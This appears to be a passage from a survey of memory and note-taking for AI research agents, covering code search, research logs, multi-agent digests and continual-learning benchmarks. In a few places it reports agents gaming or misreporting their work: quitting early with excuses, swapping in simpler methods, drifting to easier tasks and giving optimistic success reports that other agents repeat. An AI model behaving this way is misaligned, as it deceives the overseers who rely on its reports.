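Building the index takes time, but updating it is quick. SuperCoder, a programming agent, stores fingerprints of the files in its index, and after an edit it processes only the chunks that changed. According to Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *Code Isn't Memory*, the index also contains two other indexes: a list of keywords and a map of which functions call which.

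Chunks have drawbacks. A cut may fall in the middle of a function or separate a method from the class it belongs to, and a large codebase has many passages with similar wording that have nothing to do with the question. The deeper limitation is mathematical, because a single vector can only encode so much. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out a bound. Take n documents and suppose that, for every possible set of k documents, some question should return exactly that set. Every vector has length one and d numbers, and the worst document in the set has to outscore the best document outside it by at least 2γ. Then

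C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is short. Two questions that should return different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, or they could not reverse the order of the documents on which they differ. It is therefore possible to draw a ball of radius γ around each question's vector without any two overlapping. All of these balls lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of them fit, and there must be one for each set.

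If γ is 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a system needs embeddings with at least 33 dimensions to be able to return any set of 10 documents out of 10,000. It needs at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000 out of a million, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The theorem alone therefore does not limit a project with a few thousand files and a question that has ten relevant passages.

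Real embedding models fail long before they reach the bound. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like. Each question has the form "who likes X" and two right answers. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20 per cent of the right documents in their top hundred results. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, came close to a perfect score. On a smaller version with 46 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the documents and questions together.

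Keyword search has the opposite weakness. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, while one good embedding model's score fell by 39 per cent. Storing several vectors for each text is a partial remedy. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved an exponential gap between the rankings that can be expressed with one vector per text and with several. On their own test, extra training improved multi-vector models a lot but hardly helped single-vector models.

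The difficult questions for a research agent combine conditions, such as which runs used mixup and had a learning rate above 0.002. The right answers could be almost any small set of log entries, which is the case the theorem describes.

### Index or agentic search

In agentic search there may be no index. The model lists the folders, searches for a name with grep, opens a promising file, sees a reference to another one and follows it. Anthropic calls this "just in time" retrieval and points out that file names, folders and dates give the model clues. Claude Code mostly works like this, although it loads a file of project instructions at the start. The agent always reads the current files, so it doesn't depend on an index that can go out of date. But searching this way takes longer than looking something up in an index, and a badly guided agent can fill its window with material it doesn't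 need.

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly by giving agents questions about whole codebases, using four language models. An agent with a vector index answered 65.2 per cent correctly. An agent that left the searching to a grep-using subagent answered 46.2 per cent correctly, and each correct answer cost more than twice as much. The researchers traced 41.8 per cent of the second design's failures to the hand-off between the two agents, which usually went wrong without any sign of a problem, so the user got a fluent and confident wrong answer. These hand-off failures amount to about 22 per cent of all the questions, slightly more than the 19-point gap between the designs, so the study is better evidence against careless delegation than against grep.

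Bhola and colleagues isolated the index's effect more cleanly by running SuperCoder with and without it, using the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. They also ran OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on grep. The table shows averages over three runs on 91 programming tasks.

| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| A file that needed changing was among the first five reached | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
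| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The gain from switching the index on was statistically significant, but SuperCoder's lead over OpenCode was not (p = 0.087). Bhola and colleagues work for the company that makes SuperCoder. Without its index, SuperCoder still had grep, yet it found the right files far less often than OpenCode, which suggests that its makers had built the rest of the harness around the index. A 40-point improvement in finding files raised the share of tasks solved by only about 8 points, so finding the code was not the main obstacle.

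A more elaborate index can also do worse than grep. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), an agent that searched a graph of the code's structure scored 59.5 per cent on a set of real bug reports, 23.7 points behind an agent that started with grep. In a small pilot, the researchers gave an agent an optional tool for tracing function calls, but it mostly kept using grep. A typical failure with grep was that the agent found where the program called a function but never reached the function's code.

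The most careful comparison of the search methods themselves is by Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*. They searched with descriptions of real code changes and checked whether the files the programmers had edited ranked near the top. In one example, the title of a change to pandas, a Python library for data tables, was about a mistake in the documentation. The words "DOC" and "docs" led BM25 to documentation files, while the embedding model ranked the right file first. When a language model rewrote the description in terms of what the code does, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh.

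Xue and colleagues found that much of the lead embeddings had over BM25 in earlier tests came from how those tests were set up. BM25 does better on whole files than on small chunks, and once they allowed for this, the lead on well-written descriptions shrank from 0.121 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had a language model guess the names, file paths and error messages that the relevant code might contain, and added these guesses to the keyword search. With this change, BM25 at least matched the embedding model on every set of Python questions. An agent that chooses its own search terms does something similar each time it searches. Combining the two rankings worked better than either alone, and none of about 30 methods for choosing between them for each question reliably beat the combination.

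The choice of search tool made little difference to whole agents. On 96 tasks, the share in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by no more than about 4 percentage points whether it had grep, a keyword index, a vector index or an automatic choice between them. On 30 of those tasks, the share ranged from 3 to 30 per cent across four set-ups with three different language models. A laboratory that wants its agents to find things should probably spend money on the model before the search tool.

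### What the code leaves out

Search can only find what has been stored, and a codebase like the Dublin agent's keeps the changes that worked but not the ones the agent reversed. The reasons for the changes are lost too. A line that sets a learning rate looks the same whether it came from twenty careful comparisons or an unquestioned default, so a model reading it has little choice but to treat it as deliberate.

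One remedy is to search old transcripts, which contain the attempts that were abandoned and at least some of the reasons why. The blogger theahura, whose company sells software for agents, was so sure of this idea that the company built a product on it (*Agentics*, 2026). After months of testing models with and without access to past sessions, the company found no improvement on software tasks and suspected that the transcripts might make the models slightly worse.

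The finding applies where agents, like this company's, write detailed commit messages (the notes that go with each change to the code), explanations for reviewers and thorough documentation, and consult these before they start work. According to theahura, the useful part of each transcript is therefore already where the next agent will look, and the rest is scratch work that the earlier agent chose not to write down. Automatic learning from the record also worked poorly. Each week the company's bots review its recent work and propose changes to the agents' standing instructions, and people accept fewer than 20 per cent of the proposals.

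The post gives no test scores or task counts, so it is an experienced practitioner's report rather than a measurement. It went against the company's commercial interest, which makes it more credible. One reader objected in the comments that a fix may reflect dozens of earlier manual repairs by several colleagues, and that a later agent following a link to one example would give it too much weight.

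The result fits with GrepMem's, where the raw log helped only when a question depended on details that the summary had lost. It is less clear whether it carries over to research. In software, the current code is the main product, and an agent can usually check a doubtful point by running the tests again. In a research project, the failed attempts are a large part of the product, and checking one again may take hours of training. An agent that records its failures as carefully as theahura's agents document their code would have little use for the transcripts, but otherwise the transcripts may be the only record of those failures.

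*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent can build on its own earlier code, using 36 programming problems that grow in stages. At each stage the agent starts with an empty context and receives only the new requirements and the files it left behind. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later it has to add two more languages, then searching by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, then three further languages. An agent that built Python into every part of the first version makes its own work harder from the second stage on.

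No agent solved any problem without a mistake. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of the 196 stages. This measure is strict because the tests from earlier stages still apply, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the new stage at 28.1 per cent of stages, and met the core requirements at 66.8 per cent. Across the models, the share of stages that met the core requirements fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of a problem to 35.5 per cent at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

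The code also got steadily worse in ways that the tests did not catch. Orlanski and colleagues weighted each function by its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. They defined erosion as the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 per cent of the 473 human-written projects they examined. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages as it pasted in nearly identical blocks for each new option. Agents told to avoid such habits started with cleaner code, but it worsened at about the same rate.

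These models are now several versions old, and the study can't distinguish weak memory from weak design sense. Orlanski and colleagues did not run the same agents with notes from the earlier stages, which would have been the natural comparison. Their closest test used a prompt that made the agent write a plan before any code, which lowered the share of fully correct stages by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

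## Research logs, progress files and memos

The agents in SlopCodeBench began each stage with only their own earlier code. In a research log, an agent records its hypotheses, changes, results and reasons as it works, so later sessions can read what the code leaves out. A log entry also has an advantage over a compaction summary, because the agent writes it just after a result arrives, while the details are still in its context.

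### How a log carries a project between sessions

Agents that keep a log work in a cycle, and each round leaves enough on disk for a new session to take over:

1. The agent reads the standing instructions, which give the goal and the rules, and then the log, which gives the state of the work.
2. It chooses one next step, small enough to finish and judge.
3. It writes the plan into the log: what it expects, what exactly it will change, and what result would count as a success.
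4. It runs the experiment.
5. It records the result and, separately, its interpretation of the result.
6. It commits the code to Git, a program that stores every version of a project's files, so that anyone can match the log entry to the exact code behind it.

A model has to log its plan before a training run because the run often outlasts the session that started it. If the plan existed only in the context window, the model would find an output file in the next session and have to guess which question the run was meant to answer. Recording the result separately from the interpretation lets the model later reject an explanation without losing the measurement.

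Here is an invented entry from a project to improve an image classifier. The batch size is the number of images the network processes before each update of its weights.

> Experiment 37: larger batches
>
> Plan: Raise the batch size from 128 to 256 to shorten training. Keep the learning rate at 0.1. Adopt if accuracy stays within 0.2 points of the baseline.
>
> Result: 90.1% accuracy, against 91.2% for the baseline. Training took 85 minutes instead of 150.
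>
> Interpretation: Three baseline runs differed by at most 0.2 points, so this drop isn't noise. The training error was still falling at the end. Larger batches mean half as many updates, so the learning rate was probably too low for them. Not tested.
>
> Decision: Change reversed. Don't repeat batch size 256 at learning rate 0.1. If training time becomes a problem, try it at 0.2.
>
> Code: branch exp-37

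Suppose that a week later, in a new session, the agent decides that training is too slow. Without the log, it reads the code, sees a batch size of 128 and finds half of the GPU's memory unused, so it naturally tries doubling the batch. The run takes 85 minutes and reaches 90.1 per cent, and the agent reverses the change. Because the code is now as it was before, the agent can make the same mistake in the next session.

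If the log contained only "batch size 256: worse", the agent would save the 85 minutes but also drop an idea that has failed at just one learning rate. With the full entry, it goes straight to batch size 256 at a learning rate of 0.2, which nobody has tried. That run may fail as well, but it will give the project new information. Reading the entry takes about 150 tokens. The entry's value depends on its diagnosis, though, and later sessions would accept a wrong one just as easily.

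### A cosmology solver and its test oracle

Mishra-Sharma used this cycle at Anthropic when he had an agent write a Boltzmann solver. This kind of program follows light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe and predicts the patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Cosmologists use these solvers, chiefly CLASS and CAMB, to test theories against telescope data. He wanted a differentiable version, which also computes how each output responds to a small change in each input, because this makes fitting theories to the data much faster. Groups of specialists had already built differentiable solvers with some of CLASS's features, typically over months or years. Mishra-Sharma knew the field only in general terms and left most of the work to Claude Opus 4.6.

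The agent's memory consisted of two text files and the Git history. The first file, CLAUDE.md, held the goals, design decisions and rules. Claude Code keeps this file in the context window, and the agent could edit it as it learned. Mishra-Sharma advises users to spend most of their effort on these instructions before leaving the agent to work alone, and he revised his with Claude after a first attempt at the solver.

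The second file, CHANGELOG.md, was the log. He suggests that a good log lists the current status, finished tasks, failed approaches with reasons, tables of accuracy at important points, and known limitations. In his sample entry, the agent found the equations too "stiff" for Tsit5, a standard method for solving differential equations, and switched to Kvaerno5. Stiff means that some quantities change far faster than others. Without this entry, a later session could easily have switched back to Tsit5 to speed things up, because it does less work per step.

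The rules told the agent to commit after every meaningful piece of work, to run the tests before each commit, and never to commit code that broke a previously passing test. This let Mishra-Sharma follow the project from his phone. He also describes a simple loop for agents that stop early with an excuse. Each time the agent says it has finished, the loop sends a prompt asking whether it really has.

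A log records what the agent believed in earlier sessions, but it can't show whether the solver is correct. For that, the agent needed a test oracle, an independent check on its work, and it used the reference program CLASS. It wrote tests that compared its own numbers with those from CLASS, and ran them continually. The target was agreement to within 0.1 per cent, which is about how closely CLASS and CAMB agree with each other. A small error early in the solver's chain of calculations shifts everything after it, so an agent can compare stages with CLASS to narrow down where a discrepancy begins.

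After a few days, the solver agreed with CLASS to better than one per cent across its various outputs. This fell short of the original target, and in some conditions the errors were still too large for scientific use. For a time, the agent tested the solver at only one set of cosmological parameters, so the tests could not catch errors that appeared elsewhere. During that time, it could truthfully have logged "all tests pass" while the solver was wrong for most other parameter values. It also made mistakes with gauge conventions, which are different but equivalent ways of writing the same equations, and lost the hours mentioned earlier to bugs that an expert would have spotted.

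Anthropic took the approach much further by having Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for the processor. Claude worked across roughly 2,000 sessions to build one that could compile the Linux kernel, far more sessions than any research project described so far. But the work divides well among many parallel agents, while Mishra-Sharma judged that the solver, whose stages depend on one another, suited a single agent working in sequence. A compiler is also unusually easy to check, since each compiled program either behaves correctly or doesn't.

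Mishra-Sharma thinks that long autonomous work currently depends on the agent being able to tell whether it is making progress, for example by using a reference program, a measurable objective or a set of tests. Research on neural networks usually has a measurable objective, which is the weakest of these. The Dublin agent could see that a change had raised accuracy, but it had no reference program it could use to check its explanation for the rise.

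### Passing notes from one agent to the next

It is hard to judge from a single successful project how much difference notes make. A group at MIT came closer to an answer, beginning with a system that had no lasting notes. In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that improves computer systems by forming hypotheses and testing them in a simulator. One task was to decide which of four GPUs should handle each request to a language model. The agent found that about 26 per cent of requests had to start over because a GPU had run out of memory, so it designed a rule that holds requests back until a GPU has memory to spare. Combined with serving short prompts first, the rule cut the average response time from 40 seconds to under 23. This took about 20 simulations and less than two hours, whereas a human expert had needed more than 100 simulations and two weeks to reach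 similar insights.

Glia worked in a single context window and had to stop when the window was full. Raising its budget from 15 simulations to 100 made almost no difference, because it couldn't use the extra ones. To get around this, the researchers ran four separate copies and kept the best design, which lowered response times by a further factor of 1.4. Running more than four copies helped little. Since the copies shared nothing, each had to rediscover whatever the others had found.

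Engram, the successor, replaces the separate copies with a sequence of agents (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*). Each agent begins with an empty context window, reads a short file called the Research Digest and runs its own experiments. Before finishing, it adds a summary to the digest of what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what the next agent should do. It saves its code, logs and scores in an Archive, which later agents open only when they need a detail.

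The main test was to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. The network had 71 regions, and the best published design, by human experts, cost $626. Each method used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and had ten attempts of 100 simulator runs each. The table gives the average of the best cost in each attempt. It includes versions of Engram with parts removed to test which ones mattered.

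| Set-up | What carries over when a window fills | Average best cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nothing | $902 |
| One agent that summarises older text | A summary | $765 |
| Glia, best of four separate runs | Nothing | $706 |
| Sequence of agents without notes | The best program so far | $700 |
| Engram | Program, Digest and Archive | $662 |

Evolutionary systems, in which a model repeatedly rewrites the highest-scoring programs, did worse than Glia, with average costs from $719 to $782.

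Most of Engram's $240 advantage over a single agent came from fresh windows. Handing only the best program to a new agent saved $202, and on this problem it beat compaction, where the agent continues from a summary, by $65. The notes saved the remaining $38, which cut the gap to the experts' design from $74 to $36. Removing either the Digest or the Archive made the results slightly worse, and removing the Digest did more harm.

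One run shows how notes might help. The first approach, which cost $772, built a cheap network connecting all the destinations. The next agent turned the task into an optimisation problem for a mathematical solver, as the human experts had done, and the cost rose to $1,104. A third agent tried again, failed, and reported that it saw no way to improve. A fourth agent simplified the problem until the solver could handle it, and the cost fell to $644.

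*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a blog post by one of Engram's designers, credits the Digest, which recorded both the solver's bad score and the reason for trying it. That is plausible, and an evolutionary system would probably have discarded the idea at $1,104. But the agent that saw no opportunities also had a Digest to read, so keeping an unpopular idea in the notes doesn't ensure that the next agent will pursue it.

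In the request-routing task, Engram averaged 23.9 seconds and Glia 25.7, a gap of about 7 per cent, similar to that on the cloud task. In a task about reordering database tables so that a language model could reuse more of its cache, Engram scored 0.721, Glia 0.719 and an evolutionary system 0.714. Karimi and colleagues think Engram's main strength is solving problems where a good solution requires several coordinated changes that at first make the score worse. A better model also helped: with GPT-5.2, Engram averaged $622 on the cloud task, slightly below the human design, using an approach the experts had not used. All of these problems came with a simulator that returned a score on demand, and 100 simulator runs are a much smaller project than ten weeks of training networks.

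### Taking the memory away

Other experiments isolate the effect of memory more cleanly, though not on research tasks. *AstroMemBench* (2026) tested an agent on simulated spacecraft tasks that depended on earlier events. Without a memory system, the agent scored 62 points higher when the history was still in its context window than after a restart had emptied the window. Adding Mem0, a system that extracts facts from the history and stores them, raised the score by only 4.4 points within a single session. After a restart, it raised the score by 54.6 points, to within about 7 points of an agent that had never restarted. Ordinary retrieval did about as well as Mem0 within a session but recovered only 38.3 points after a restart. The way memory is organised therefore seems to matter most after a restart, which is when a research project needs it.

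*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested the effect of editing an agent's notes. Agents spent 30 hours exploring a simulated world and kept files of what they learned. One goal was to build as many towers as possible. The world began with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but nearly all the agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files and ran it five times on each of four goals. Its average tower count fell from six to two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. A few lines of text can therefore give a frozen model a specific ability, which it loses when they are deleted.

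Research agents use their records a great deal. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes several agents that improve training methods and share a record of all their trials. In one run, 57.9 per cent of the shell commands with identifiable targets accessed the record's files. Agents that consult the record this often would behave very differently without it, though frequent reading does not prove that it helps them.

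### How research systems organise their records

Engram's Digest is a single file that grows by one summary per agent. Larger systems split the record, because what a new session should read first is much shorter than what it may need later.

*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the simplest division, between a complete log and a page of notes. Its agent writes programs for problems with an automatic score, and the harness stores every program and result in a log that nobody edits. The agent also keeps a page of free-form notes, which it rewrites completely after each attempt. The notes describe the idea behind each approach, the details that mattered, and the most useful open question. Each new attempt starts with these notes, the latest program and its result, and the best score so far. The agent can also make up to five look-ups in the log by attempt number.

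On 49 programming problems, the system's average score beat the best of three evolutionary systems by 6.1 points with one small model and 6.9 with another, at similar cost. The evolutionary systems show the model only a selection of earlier programs, so the comparison supports keeping everything and reading selectively. But the systems also differ in how they choose what to try next, so the gain may not all come from the notes.

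Épi, the mathematics agent, separates short-term memory, for the current investigation, from long-term memory, for later ones. Its records include lessons (findings that might help elsewhere) and dead ends. At the end of a session, the agent writes a handover note with the current state and the next steps. In the next session, it receives the memory records that seem relevant and can open the code and detailed notes behind them.

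Épi keeps each approach on its own Git branch, with its code, tests and notes, so an agent can return to an abandoned method months later and continue from any saved version. A fixed verifier checks every candidate by the same rules throughout an investigation, as CLASS did for the cosmology solver. A different model reviews the agent's assessment of its own progress, and Épi stores that review for later sessions.

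*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a linked collection of pages instead of a diary. One region holds lasting knowledge, with pages for topics, papers, background, concepts, methods and people. The other holds the current project, with pages for ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews. More than twenty types of two-way link connect the pages. Every project page has a status. An idea, for example, moves from proposed to testing and ends as tested, validated or failed. When a project ends, its findings and failures go into the lasting region, where the next project can use them.

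AutoSci also checks what goes into the record. A program tests whether each page has the right form and working links, and a separate reviewing agent tests whether the evidence supports the content. A page that fails stays in quarantine until someone resolves the problem.

The two designs probably suit different kinds of question. In AutoSci, an agent can follow links from a method to the experiments that used it, including failed ones. In Épi, finding a dead end depends on the memory store returning it at the right moment, but the agent can then reopen the exact code and continue from there. Nobody has measured how much either design contributes. Huang and colleagues did not run Épi without its memory, and Qian and colleagues did not run AutoSci without its linked pages.

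Épi-turbo, a cheaper version of Épi for short programming tasks, works in one continuous session where possible instead of restarting from an empty context. It relies on a written record only when a session has to end. This hints that its designers consider a handover worth avoiding when the work fits in one window.

Elaborate records also tend to grow. In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026), a physician and researcher, documented 115 days of his work with an agent that kept lasting memory. By the end, the workspace held 502 files related to memory and 57 skill files. The agent's logs recorded 74 million tokens over 25 days in May, 83 per cent of them cache reads, mostly text the system had already processed. He had no comparison group and found no drop in the number of instructions he had to give, partly because he delegated more kinds of work as the system grew.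 He concludes that the agent expanded what he could take on, but that he can't show it made him more efficient.

### Four attempts to produce a research paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) suggests that research agents need much more than good notes, though successful projects can give the opposite impression. Trehan and Chopra gave a set of agents four machine learning ideas and tried to get from idea to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, in six roles. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the papers. The agents' only shared memory was a folder of files for each idea.

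| Idea | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in a card game | Abandoned during coding | The agent wrote a simplified version and kept returning to an outdated library |
| Planning ahead in an environment with random outcomes | Failed at evaluation | The agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one, and the test was too easy to separate them |
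| Training a model of an environment on what an image-and-language model perceives, instead of on pixels | Failed at evaluation | The rebuilt baseline performed 95 per cent below published results |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules from the inconsistency of its answers | Published | The agent ignored part of the data and had trouble with memory |

The fourth idea also failed as a detector. One of the agents proposed studying why, and the resulting paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

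Trehan and Chopra describe several failures of memory. The coding agent invented experiment settings instead of looking them up in the plan, so conditions varied from run to run without explanation. It also called functions it had written earlier with the wrong arguments. When writing the paper, it worked from the most recent files and never went back to the original idea, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no reason for doing them.

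The researchers added a settings file that every task had to use, and they told the agent to end each session by logging the work done, the decisions and their reasons, and every file created or changed. The agent could add entries but never delete or shorten old ones. Unlike Engram's Digest or Épi's handover note, the log was not to include plans. This helped, but as the logs grew, the number of files became a problem.

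Memory was a main problem only in the attempt that succeeded. The other three failed because the agents drifted towards easier versions of the task, fell back on habits from training, or designed experiments that couldn't answer the question. This suggests that better notes would not have made those three attempts succeed, but the evidence is thin because it comes from four ideas and the researchers' own observations, with no runs that left out the logs.

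In several cases, the coding agent didn't follow the right information even though it was already written down. The plan and instruction files explained how to use Modal, the cloud service that ran the experiments, yet the agent kept using an outdated command. In the card-game project, it had instructions to use a newer library, but whenever an unrelated error appeared, it blamed the library and switched back to the old one. The evaluating agents relied on the coding agent's optimistic reports instead of the raw output, so they repeated its claims of success.

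The models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow written instructions more reliably. But a longer log would not help an agent that reads the correct note and still does what it learned in training, because the agent has not forgotten anything.

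## Learning in context from one's own results

Notes and transcripts help a project only if they change what the agent does next. Researchers describe this by treating an agent as a policy, a rule that maps its situation to its next action. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, distinguish two kinds:

stateless: πₜ = π(xₜ)

stateful: πₜ = π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, xₜ is the current task and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier tasks and the rewards the agent earned on them. In a frozen model the weights fix π, so only H can grow. Such an agent learns in context if π picks better actions when it has more history.

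Recalling a result is easier than learning from it. An agent can copy the classifier's accuracy at batch size 256 from the invented log entry in its notes. It has learned from that run if it then chooses a better experiment, such as the same batch size with a higher learning rate. It has learned something more general if it also reconsiders the learning rate when it shortens training in some other way. The tests of planted facts in long texts measure only recall.

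### How attention can learn from examples

Attention can carry out a simple form of learning without changing any weights. Suppose the context window contains earlier cases, each with a list of numbers xᵢ describing what the agent changed and a result yᵢ, and the model has to predict the result for a new case x. Ordinary training would fit a list of weights w by gradient descent, which adjusts w in small steps to reduce the squared error. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives

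w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

prediction = w · x = η Σᵢ (x · xᵢ) yᵢ

The second line is the attention formula without the exponential or the division that makes the weights add up to one. The new case supplies the query, the old cases supply the keys, and the old cases' results, multiplied by η, are the values. For example, let x be the number of times the agent has doubled some setting. If one doubling added 0.4 points of accuracy and two added 0.8, the predicted gain for three doublings with a step size of η = 0.2 is 1.2 points.

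The algebra proves that attention can do this, but a large language model reading a research log may well be doing something quite different. *Been There, Done That* (2018) provides older evidence that a frozen network can improve through experience. Its agent repeatedly chose between two options with different chances of a reward, and could retrieve memories of earlier rounds. The agent's regret (the reward it lost by not choosing the better option) fell during the evaluation, when its weights were frozen.

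### Six tasks with something to discover

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues released six sequences of related tasks, 301 in all, to measure learning. They built new sequences instead of stringing existing test questions together because solving one maths problem need not help with the next. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training, and working on the early tasks gives the agent clues to it. Two or three specialists reviewed each design to check that it was realistic and that a learner could improve.

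| Sequence | Length | What the agent can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a database | 40 questions | Names, units and quirks of the tables | Correct answers after few queries |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are | Working fixes in few steps |
| Mapping a radio band | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true map |
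| Estimating survival from medical studies | 20 datasets | How variables in different studies correspond | Closeness to the true survival rates |
| Playing poker against fixed opponents | 120 hands | Each opponent's habits | Chips won |
| Forecasting furniture sales in three cities | 12 years | Growth rates by product and place | Accurate forecasts |

The database contains Amazon product data and reviews in ten tables with obscure column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for office products and musical instruments. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer earns the fraction of queries left unused, so a correct answer after three queries earns 0.8. An agent that remembers which tables hold the electronics reviews can answer a later question about them almost immediately.

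After question 20, a migration reorganises the database. Electronics gets a new price column with updated prices, but the old column remains, so a query based on old knowledge still runs and returns outdated numbers. One table gets a new name and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it. The agent has to notice which of its beliefs are out of date and keep the rest.

### The gain formula

To measure gain, Asawa and colleagues compare a run that keeps its history with one that starts afresh on each task. They then divide the difference in average reward by the room for improvement:

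normalised gain = (r̄_stateful − r̄_stateless) / (r_max − r̄_stateless)

Here r̄ is the average reward and r_max is the highest possible average. Without the division, the measured gain of a system that starts at 0.9 out of 1 could never exceed 0.1.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 points on the 40 database questions when it kept its history and 8.20 when it did not. The averages per question are 0.551 and 0.205, and the maximum is 1, so the normalised gain is (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6 per cent. Each system's main score is the average of its normalised gains on the six sequences.

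The next table gives these averages, with 95 per cent intervals, for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tested most widely. "Full context" keeps the whole history in the window. The notepad is a page of notes that the model updates at every step. Mem0, the fact-extracting system from the spacecraft tests, retrieves the ten most relevant facts, and ACE revises a playbook of advice after each task. Claude Code and Codex each continue a single conversation and compact it when it gets long.

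| Model | Memory | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 (one run) | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
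| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Newer or larger models did not always learn more. With full context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent, less than the smaller Sonnet. The cheap Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 per cent.

### Does plain context beat memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in the window works better than using systems built to manage memory. Their table only partly supports this. Full context clearly beat ACE, which cost more than three times as much. It also beat the notepad on both models above, though the intervals nearly overlap. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did slightly better, with 9.4 per cent against 6.2. On GPT-5.4, the only model they tested with Mem0, full context and Mem0 tied at almost the same cost. Claude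 Code's interval also overlaps with that of full context on the same model.

The results for individual sequences weaken the claim further. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more than full context on the database, bug-fix and poker sequences, and less on the other three. Full context had the highest gain of the five GPT-5.4 set-ups only on the radio band sequence.

Poker accounts for about 4.6 of the 7.2 points by which Sonnet did better with full context than with the notepad. Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands when it began each hand with no memory, and 115 with its notepad. The opponents follow fixed rules but change several times during the sequence, so one plausible explanation is that the notes described the wrong opponent. Sales forecasting, which has just 12 tasks, contributes nearly half of Sonnet's 25.4 per cent.

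The error ranges for gain are also too narrow because they leave out chance variation in the baseline. The researchers ran most stateful systems five times but each stateless baseline only once, and they reported the same error ranges for gain as for reward. On the bug fixes, the baselines for GPT-5.4 ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 points, a wider spread than several of the gains.

As of late November 2026, the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same 12 systems, although the company's other leaderboards included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The leaderboard averages the results a little differently. On GPT-5.4 it shows a gain of 22.4 per cent for Mem0 and 18.9 per cent for full context, while Claude Code and full context tie on Sonnet. Nobody has published scores for the newest models on the whole benchmark, though Anthropic has since used the database task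 to study how its models take notes. The ranking may not hold for the newest models, because in *SCLATE* (2026), a comparison of three harnesses and ten models, the models differed widely in how they used the same memory.

Asawa warned in his talk that the sequences were of medium length and may have been too short to show the limits of plain context. The Dublin project's full transcript would not have fitted in a context window.

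### Old beliefs and recent cases

An agent that keeps its history can still lose what it knew or fail to revise it. Continual learning researchers call the ability to keep useful knowledge stability and the ability to take in new evidence plasticity, and external memory needs both. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, an agent that saves records freely picks up new facts quickly, but duplicate and contradictory records then crowd useful ones out of its limited context window.

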